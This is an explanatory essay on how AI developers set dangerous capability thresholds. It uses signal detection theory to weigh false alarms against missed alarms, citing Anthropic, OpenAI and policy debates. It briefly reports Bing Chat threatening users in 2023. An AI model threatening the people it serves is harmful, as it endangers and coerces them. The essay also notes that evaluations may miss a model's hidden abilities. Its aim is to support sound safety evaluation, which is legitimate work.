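# False alarms and missed alarms in setting dangerous capability thresholds for AI

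## Capability thresholds and the two ways they can fail

A capability threshold, or red line, is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer of an AI model must add safeguards or stop. Leading AI companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they worry about and what they promise to do if a model has them. These thresholds usually cover help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on well-defended computer systems, and AI research that a model carries out with little human involvement. Safeguards are measures against misuse or theft of a model, or unauthorised action by it, such as filters on its answers, limits on who may use it and monitoring of what it does.

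Developers could tie their precautions to computing power or risk instead of capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares these options. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A limit on risk itself, such as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of damage, comes closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI. Most frameworks use capability as a compromise. The brief leaves open how a developer should determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

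A developer can make two errors when judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A false alarm is declaring a crossing that has not happened, and a missed alarm is treating a model as below the threshold when it has crossed it. With a given set of imperfect tests, a developer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

### From a test score to safeguards

A dangerous capability test is a structured check of whether a model can do something useful to a person planning serious harm. Developers normally set the threshold before they design the tests, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes. The results depend on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to draw out a model's best performance. A low score caused by poor prompting is not evidence that the model is safe.

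Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows how far a threshold can be from anything a tester can measure directly. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) says a model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond what public tools and research offer and lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. No company will test this by having non-experts try to produce and deploy one, so Amazon's evaluators used automated benchmarks, including one on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had.

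Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a rough order in which developers use increasingly demanding tests. For a model well behind the leaders, they may only need to show that it scores lower than an earlier model already judged safe. If it doesn't, they can look for a skill that novices can't make progress without, such as practical laboratory technique, and check whether the model supplies it. In the most demanding tests, novices work through a simulation of a large part of an attack, with and without the model.

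Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers the response the developer promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments", in which the developer takes a specified step if a model reaches a predefined level. The step can be large. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack, and it paused some of its internal work on the model, according to iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter security for the company's research environments and wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin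 (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI took these steps on what it called preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

Any such decision has one of four outcomes.

| | The developer sounds the alarm | The developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is over the threshold** | Hit: a dangerous model gets safeguards | Missed alarm: a dangerous model goes without them |
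| **The model is under the threshold** | False alarm: a safe model carries safeguards it does not need | Correct silence: a safe model goes ahead unburdened |

The developer knows which column it is in. It usually does not know the row.

### Overlapping scores

The theory of such decisions comes from radar, where an operator must decide whether a faint signal is an aircraft or noise. David Green and John Swets applied it to the study of perception in their 1966 textbook *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, and other researchers have since used it in medicine, weather forecasting and airport security. *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (Swets, 1992) described the task common to these fields as turning evidence that varies by degree into a yes or a no.

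*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory using eye pressure and glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 must come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 from a diseased one, but a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Any cut-off within that range will therefore misclassify some eyes.

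On a capability test, safe models, those under the capability threshold, would get scores scattered around one average, and dangerous models would get scores scattered around a higher one. The test's discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations (the usual measure of scatter). At d′ = 0, the two groups score alike and the test is worthless. At d′ = 1.5, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random dangerous model outscores a random safe one about 86% of the time.

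The developer still has to pick a score, called the criterion, at which to sound the alarm. Swets and colleagues call it the "decision threshold", which is confusing in a field where "threshold" already means a level of ability. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that score above the criterion, and specificity is the share of safe models that score below it, so the false alarm rate is one minus the specificity. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate both rise when the developer lowers the criterion and fall when the developer raises it. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve rises from the corner where the alarm never sounds to the corner where it always does, and the developer's choice of criterion sets one point on it, called the operating point.

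Swets and colleagues use illustrative numbers for mammography to show the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. A radiologist who acts on any probability of cancer above 5% might catch 80 of 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. With the same x-rays and a threshold of 2%, the radiologist would catch 95 of the cancers but falsely alarm 50 of the healthy women.

The x-rays are no better, which can be checked with a formula from the National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias*: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where the hit rate is the sensitivity and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the radiologist, d′ is between 1.6 and 1.7 at both settings. Someone who looked only at the hit rate, which rose from 80% to 95%, would wrongly conclude that the test had improved.

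The same mistake is easy to make with AI. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the success rate against a safe model is instead 85%, a failed attack cuts those odds by only a third. A laboratory that reports only how often its attacks succeed against unsafe models therefore omits the success rate against safe models, which readers need to judge how much a failed attack shows.

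Only a better test reduces both errors at once, and it has to be much better. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns calculate the error rates for a screener who is equally likely to err in either direction, using d′ to measure how well the screener tells the two cases apart. Each rate is about 30% at d′ = 1, about 15% at d′ = 2, and approaches 5% only when d′ passes 3. Their table of published d′ values lists 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for the blood test for prostate cancer, and values of 3 or more are rare.

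### Where to put the criterion

Say a model has taken the test and, in the light of its score, the probability that it is dangerous is q. If the developer sounds the alarm, it risks a false one, at an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FA. If it stays silent, it risks a miss, at an expected cost of q × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is above 1/21, a little under 5%. If the two are equally bad, it should act when the probability is above 50%.

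To get from here to a rule about scores takes one more ingredient, the base rate p, which is the share of tested models that are in fact over the threshold. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after the test equal the odds before it, p/(1 − p), times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often dangerous models get that score than safe models do. Substitute this into the first rule and it becomes: sound the alarm when

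likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [C_FA / C_miss].

The two inequalities are the same rule in different units. Swets and colleagues credit the likelihood-ratio form to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for electronic signals.

Doctors derived the probability form separately. In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. Their answer, restated by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues in *The threshold model revisited* (2018), was 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H/(H + B), the fraction above. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) derives the same fraction for alerts sent to an organisation's computer-security staff.

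The costs in these formulas are net costs. The cost of a miss is how much more it costs to miss a dangerous model than to catch it, and the cost of a false alarm is how much more it costs to raise an alarm over a safe model than to leave it alone. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) works through American figures on lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 and a detected case cost $4,361, so detection saved $1,798. A false positive cost $168 and a true negative $63, a difference of $105. The rule should therefore use a ratio of about 17 to 1, rather than the 37 to 1 obtained from the raw costs of the two errors.

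If the safeguards would barely slow an attacker down, failing to detect a dangerous AI model adds little harm, however terrible the attack, because detecting it would have prevented little. The argument for early alarms therefore also depends on the response to an alarm being effective.

The base rate can shift the best criterion as much as the costs can. Kaivanto and Steel take a tuberculosis test with d′ = 1, hold the cost ratio at 400 to 1, and vary only how common the disease is. At the United States prevalence of 5 in 10,000, the best criterion catches 14% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. At the prevalence of 87 in 10,000 in Zambia's Lusaka province, the best criterion catches 96% of cases and wrongly flags 78% of healthy people. Because the costs are identical, the higher false alarm rate in Lusaka doesn't reflect greater caution.

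### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a test has d′ = 1.5, an ordinary value for a diagnostic test, and one in ten tested models is over the threshold. If the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the average safe score, where β is the right-hand side of the likelihood-ratio rule. Here (1 − p)/p is 9, so β is 9/20 = 0.45 if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 9 if they are equally bad.

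| | A miss costs 20 times a false alarm | The costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger that justifies an alarm | 4.8% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio that justifies an alarm | 0.45 | 9 |
| Criterion, in standard deviations above the average safe score | 0.22 | 2.21 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 24% |
| False alarms among safe models | 41% | 1.3% |
| Of 1,000 models: dangerous ones caught, out of 100 | 90 | 24 |
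| Of 1,000 models: safe ones flagged, out of 900 | 372 | 12 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 19% | 66% |

The test and the models are the same in both columns. With the 20-to-1 cost ratio, the optimal criterion gives about one true alarm in five. An engineer who saw the other four come to nothing might well decide that the test was broken or the safety team too cautious. The developer should even sound the alarm on some scores that safe models get twice as often as dangerous ones, because a likelihood ratio of 0.45 is enough. With equal costs, the optimal criterion gives two true alarms in three, which looks more professional, but it misses three in four dangerous models.

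If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as 20, the lenient criterion produces a loss of about 572 units per 1,000 models. Using the strict criterion by mistake would produce about 1,537, and skipping the test and putting safeguards on every model would produce 900. If the two errors count equally, the strict criterion produces a loss of 88 units, compared with 382 for the lenient one and 100 for never sounding the alarm. A test of this quality is therefore very useful to someone who considers misses much worse than false alarms, but adds very little for someone who considers the two errors equally bad and dangerous models uncommon.

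A better test improves results at both cost ratios. With d′ = 3 and everything else unchanged, sensitivity at the 20-to-1 ratio rises to 96%, while false alarms fall to 11% of safe models. At equal costs, sensitivity rises from 24% to 78%, and false alarms stay at about 1%.

Sometimes a developer should add safeguards without waiting for the test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added two limits to their treatment rule. A doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between them. Below the lower limit the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper limit the doctor should treat without testing. For a test with the lenient pass mark in the table, and ignoring the cost of testing, the limits are prior probabilities of about 2% and 23%. A developer who accepted the 20-to-1 ratio and already put the chance of danger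 at 30% should add the safeguards straight away, since even a reassuring result would leave the probability at about 7%, above the 4.8% that justifies an alarm.

An outsider can also apply the rule in reverse, which Kaivanto and Steel call reverse engineering. From the criterion, the base rate and the quality of the test, the outsider works out the cost ratio that would justify the criterion. A developer who used the test above at the same base rate, and tolerated false alarms on only about 1% of safe models, would be acting as if a miss were no worse than a false alarm. The developer may never have believed that, because it may have chosen the criterion out of habit or convenience. Kaivanto and Steel treat the implied values as ones that would justify the choice, whether or not anyone held them.

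This arithmetic is more reliable in medicine, where researchers can find out who really had the disease, sometimes by autopsy, and plot the two distributions from the results. AI developers have no comparable set of models known to be dangerous, so the d′ and the base rate they put into the rule are largely judgements. The balance between the two errors would be a value judgement even with perfect data, as Scurich and colleagues stress for airport screening.

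### The height of the line and the standard of evidence

A developer has to decide how much dangerous ability puts a model over a threshold, and how much evidence to require before saying that a model has crossed it. People who describe thresholds as "strict" or "cautious" tend not to distinguish between these two choices.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for cyberattack, High and Critical, whose wording *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way for a model to be Critical is to find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws that the defenders do not yet know about) in many hardened real-world systems. Critical is the higher threshold, but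 neither definition specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a model meets it, so the company could be lenient or demanding about evidence at either level.

The philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, which Kaivanto and Steel retell, it takes more evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The stakes affect how much evidence one should want, but not what counts as a lethal dose or a defective buckle.

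A pass mark alone doesn't show which of these choices a developer has made. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to every model that scores at least 60% on a virology exam. It may regard a model that good at virology as dangerous in itself. Or its line may be like Amazon's, a novice with a working weapon, and 60% is the score at which it can no longer rule that out. If careful studies then find that novices who use the model still fail to make a weapon, the alarm was false if the developer drew the second line, but true if it drew the first. "False alarm" therefore has no definite meaning until the developer says where its line is.

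When a developer moves the line, it changes which models count as dangerous. This changes the base rate, the harm from missing a dangerous model, and often how well a given test separates dangerous models from the rest. A lower line includes more models and, on the whole, milder harms. Moving the criterion changes only the balance between false alarms and missed alarms. A safety buffer, which is a margin between the score that triggers action and the level the developer believes to be dangerous, is a lenient criterion, although it looks like a low line to outsiders.

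Most published advice concerns where to set the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that developers agree on the dangerous level while designing a test and not revisit it after seeing the results. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers define risk limits specifically enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. This advice is sensible but incomplete. Two experts can accept the same definition, look at the same scores, and still disagree about whether to sound the alarm, because one thinks dangerous models are rare and the other thinks missing one would be ruinous.

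Some people would sound the alarm whenever they cannot rule out danger, others would wait until someone has demonstrated it, and a third group would replace the single alarm with graded warnings. Once they agree on where the threshold lies, they disagree because they estimate four quantities differently: how well the tests distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, how common dangerous models are among those tested, how much harm a missed alarm does, and how much harm a false alarm does.

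## The case for sounding the alarm when danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger protections against help with weapons of mass destruction than any earlier Claude model had. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but said its policy allows it to "err on the side of caution" when it is unsure. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, described the danger as a novice terrorist using the model to make a far more destructive weapon than he could without it. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Kaplan said, but if the company could not rule the risk out, "we want to bias towards caution".

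This policy rests on the claim that a missed alarm would do more harm than a false one. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic had paid for some extra computing and more than 100 security controls, and its filters would sometimes block a legitimate question. It could later remove or adjust the protections, and said it might do so if further testing cleared the model. If Opus 4 was above the threshold and Anthropic had left the protections off, nobody could have undone an attack. A developer also cannot recall a model once outsiders have copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. In a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that a model's risks spread "irreversibly once weights are released".

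The possible losses are also very large. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for capabilities that carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. If safeguards had a one in a thousand chance of averting a $100 billion catastrophe, society would break even if a developer spent $100 million on them.

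The harm from a missed alarm can be irreversible, which strengthens the case for sounding the alarm beyond what the size of the harm alone would justify. If a developer puts safeguards on a model that might be dangerous, it can keep testing the model and remove them if better evidence shows they aren't needed, so the burden of a false alarm is temporary. Without safeguards, the developer may not learn that the model is dangerous until someone has used it in an attack.

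The argument is weaker where false alarms do lasting damage, for instance if a delay lets a less careful competitor take the lead. People also weigh the two errors differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside inspection of AI companies, notes that some people would more readily accept needless audits, while others would more readily accept missed dangers.

### How a rule-out test works

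Since nobody can safely test the dangerous task itself, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends proxy tasks, which resemble the dangerous task but are safe to carry out. Most proxies are also much easier, and an easy proxy can serve as a rule-out test, where failing shows that a model is safe but passing does not show that it is dangerous.

To talk a novice through making a weapon, a model would need to understand how laboratory work goes wrong, so it should be able to answer exam questions on the subject. If it can't answer them, even when skilled testers try hard to get its best performance, it can't guide the novice either. But a model that can answer them may still be unable to guide the novice, just as most people who can run a kilometre can't run a marathon.

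*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous capability tests, gives the example of a multiple-choice exam on laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. If a model scores below 60%, that is strong evidence that it lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, because choosing among printed answers is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, and the developer would need to test further.

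Suppose one in ten tested models is dangerous, and 98% of dangerous models pass an easy test. The share of passing models that are dangerous then depends on how many safe models also pass.

| | Half of safe models pass | Nine in ten safe models pass |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger before the test | 10% | 10% |
| Probability after a fail | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Probability after a pass | 18% | 11% |
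| Share of safe models that the test clears | 50% | 10% |

At the 20-to-1 cost ratio, the developer should act above a 4.8% probability of danger, and this model is already at 10% before the test. The developer should therefore add safeguards by default and leave them off only if the test result brings the probability below 4.8%. If the model passes, the safeguards stay, so a developer who relies on easy tests has to act on a pass even though it proves very little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *Claude 4 You* when Opus 4 came out: "What matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in."

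The developer can run a harder test before acting, if it has one and has time. As models improve, more of the safe ones pass the easy tests, as in the right-hand column, so those tests can rule out danger for very few models. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run and use within about a year. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still be safe, since success in a controlled test may not carry over to the real world. But the developer would have no practical way left to check, so Karnofsky concludes that it should assume a strong possibility of danger and accept costly safeguards.

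A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if several other things are true. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers might argue that a system is safe, breaks the argument into claims that a developer would have to defend. The dangerous plan must require the proxy task. The model must fail the task even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of it, and fine-tuning must reliably bring out hidden abilities. The model must also stay incapable while it is in use, even if people modify it. If any of these claims is false, the result can be a missed alarm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the general point that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do, and it may do better outside them.

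A proxy can correlate with the real task and still be useless for ruling out danger, if some models fail the proxy but can do the dangerous task by another route. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks before researchers extend its results to dissimilar ones, but a proxy could meet that standard and still miss such models.

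### Deciding in advance and leaving a margin

People who favour early alarms usually want developers to commit to a response before any model is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these "if-then commitments" in 2023, explains them in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In his version, the developer also promises to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. He calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

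One reason to decide early is that safeguards can take longer to build than the next model. When Karnofsky wrote, developers had no reliable defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and no guarantee of finding one by any particular date. A company that expects to reach a tripwire in two years can hire security staff now.

People can also agree on an if-then commitment, which settles who will act and how if a dangerous capability appears, without agreeing on when it will appear. Those who expect it next year know that its arrival would trigger safeguards, while those who doubt it will ever arrive give up little beyond the cost of testing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) contrasts this with official risk planning, which usually starts from predictions. The United Kingdom's national risk assessment, for instance, leaves out emerging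 risks more than two years away.

Karnofsky admits that his tripwires aren't based on thorough research. He argues that AI companies aren't waiting for a full cost-benefit analysis before they build larger systems, so they shouldn't wait for one before committing to safeguards. This is a good reply to a company that demands rigour only from its safety team, but it doesn't show that any particular tripwire is in the right place.

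The same thinking supports a safety buffer, and *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives several reasons for one. The testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, and people may later find better ways to do so. A buffer can also give the company months of warning before a model reaches the threshold. A developer that uses easy tests cannot avoid having some buffer, because a model will pass them well before it can do the dangerous task. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* likewise advises safety margins large enough to absorb errors in estimating the risk and in the safeguards.

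A commitment to act when danger cannot be ruled out still needs a probability threshold. Karnofsky concedes in his Carnegie Endowment primer that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely, so a developer who took the phrase literally would sound the alarm for every model. In practice, ruling danger out must mean bringing its probability below some threshold. That threshold is 4.8% if a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, but 0.1% if it is 1,000 times as bad. Two developers who both promise to act whenever they can't rule out danger could therefore behave quite differently.

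### What happens when people wait for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for strong evidence of danger before acting is not a neutral position. They say that people who demand evidence first tend to get inaction, because the available evidence understates the risks. They are writing about regulation, and they criticize, among others, California governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

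Evidence of danger can be missing partly because companies hold much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that a court might later read about. Unprecedented disasters also leave no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

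Industries have exploited demands for proof to delay action. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who urged Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret the company's campaign of delay: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

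These examples show that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but not how often demanding proof is a mistake, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair count would include scares that came to nothing. The argument about biased evidence is stronger, and it applies to a company judging its own model as much as to a legislature. If the evidence is biased towards safety, a probability of danger estimated from it will be too low, and the developer should correct it upwards before weighing it against the harms of false and missed alarms.

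Their conclusion is also narrower than their title suggests. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, such as duties to register a model or report on its risks, which govern how developers go about it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence and applying them too widely creates only some unnecessary paperwork. For capability thresholds, this is a good argument for a very sensitive alarm when the response is closer testing and outside scrutiny, but it gives much less support to an alarm that stops a release.

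### Treating every new model as dangerous

At the extreme, a developer treats every new model as potentially dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) announced that the company was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cyber capability, the lower of its two thresholds for cyberattack. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking exercises, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

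As an alarm, this plan has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Whether that is wasteful depends on the prior probability of danger. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the developer uses the easy test, which nine in ten safe models pass. Once the prior exceeds 20%, even a model that fails the test is too risky to release without safeguards, so the developer may as well protect every model without testing. With the test that only half of safe models pass, the prior has to exceed about 56%. After a jump from 27% to 76% in three months, OpenAI could reasonably have thought there was more than a 20% chance that its next model was High.

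OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex was very capable at cybersecurity but still below the High threshold. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

The main objection to an alarm that always sounds is that it carries no information. It is as likely to sound for a safe model as for a dangerous one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a government deciding whether to warn hospitals about a new hacking tool would learn nothing from it. Precautionary alarms can confuse outsiders even when they don't always sound. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. That sounds like a finding, but OpenAI's announcement presented the classification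 as a precaution.

Defenders of the policy can accept all this and reply that an alarm may still be worth having because of the precautions it prompts. A driver who wears a seat belt on every journey isn't predicting which one will end in a crash, but is wearing the belt when it does. OpenAI's December announcement described work on monitoring for malicious use, attempts by outside experts to break its defences, and a planned programme to give vetted defenders greater access. Eight weeks later, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex with what it called its most comprehensive cybersecurity safeguards so far. Anthropic similarly said that acting early with Opus 4 allowed it to develop and refine its protections before it needed them.

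This reply works for safeguards that are easy enough to put on every model. Karnofsky makes about the same distinction. He argues that developers should adopt quick, easy measures that would deal with a risk as soon as that risk is even somewhat plausible, and that they need if-then commitments only for measures that are burdensome or slow to prepare. A company that paused work on every new model would never finish one. When OpenAI did pause some work on Astra in August 2026, it was responding to an alarm that earlier models had not triggered. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company had assessed those models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical.

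## The case for sounding the alarm only when danger has been shown

In May 2026 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against precautionary limits on AI in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that people will misuse AI, but they think a precautionary limit needs an especially strong justification, "since we are restricting activity without clear evidence that the harms will materialize". They also think it burdens the wrong people, because the public loses a useful tool so that a few criminals can't have it.

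Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about governments. A developer that puts safeguards on its own model restricts only itself and its customers, so it needs less justification than a government does. Applied to capability thresholds, their reasoning still favours high specificity, meaning that a developer should rarely treat a safe model as dangerous, even if it misses some dangerous ones.

### What a model adds to existing tools

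A model that explains how a virus spreads gives a terrorist nothing new if Wikipedia has the same explanation. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore propose judging open models, whose weights anyone can download, by their marginal risk. This is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. An analyst first identifies the threat, the likely attacker, how much of the harm already happens and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model increases the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

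They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Their own analysis found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same ones. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people.

The finding about software flaws is out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A reassuring estimate of marginal risk therefore goes out of date quickly. This doesn't discredit the method used by Kapoor and colleagues, who expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved.

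Other safety fields use similar comparisons. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). In AI, the Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Meta reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

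In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno describes two biology studies. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people attempted laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed its several stages. A developer that looked only at the written protocols might sound an alarm that the laboratory results would not support. The laboratory results don't prove safety, though, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect and newer models may help more.

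Marginal risk also depends on which baseline a new model is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they use the technology of about 2023 or the most dangerous models already available. Suppose each new model raises the chance of an attack by 5% over the one before. No single release looks alarming, but after ten the chance is 63% higher. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Comparing against competitors has a similar problem. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that if one company weakens its safeguards, many others could do the same in response.

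A fixed baseline from before modern AI would solve most of this. The increase should also be measured in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Even with a good baseline, marginal risk only helps a developer decide where to set the threshold, not how much evidence to require before declaring that a model has crossed it. For example, Anthropic worried about what Opus 4 would add to a novice's abilities, and it added safeguards without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Anyone who wants fewer false alarms needs a separate argument about how much evidence to require.

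### How much evidence a restriction needs

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further. He would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems".

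Bommasani's group asks for more evidence as the commitment grows, so weak evidence can still justify measures that require little commitment. Casper and colleagues criticize the group's proposals as vague and easy to misuse as an excuse for delay, but their distinction between process rules and substantive rules leads to a similar conclusion. Casado's condition is harder to meet than the group's, because nobody has said how much understanding would be enough.

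Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give a broader reason for patience. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anyone treating them as a separate species. Their preferred defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began spreading across the internet, companies patched their software faster and paid outsiders to report flaws, and people did not restrict access to computers. In biology, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which helps whether or not the buyer used AI.

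The more resilient society is to attacks, the less harm a missed alarm does, and the more evidence a developer can reasonably wait for before sounding the alarm. But the defences have to exist first. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little to build them, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. Until that changes, resilience is a better reason to spend money on defences than to tolerate missed alarms.

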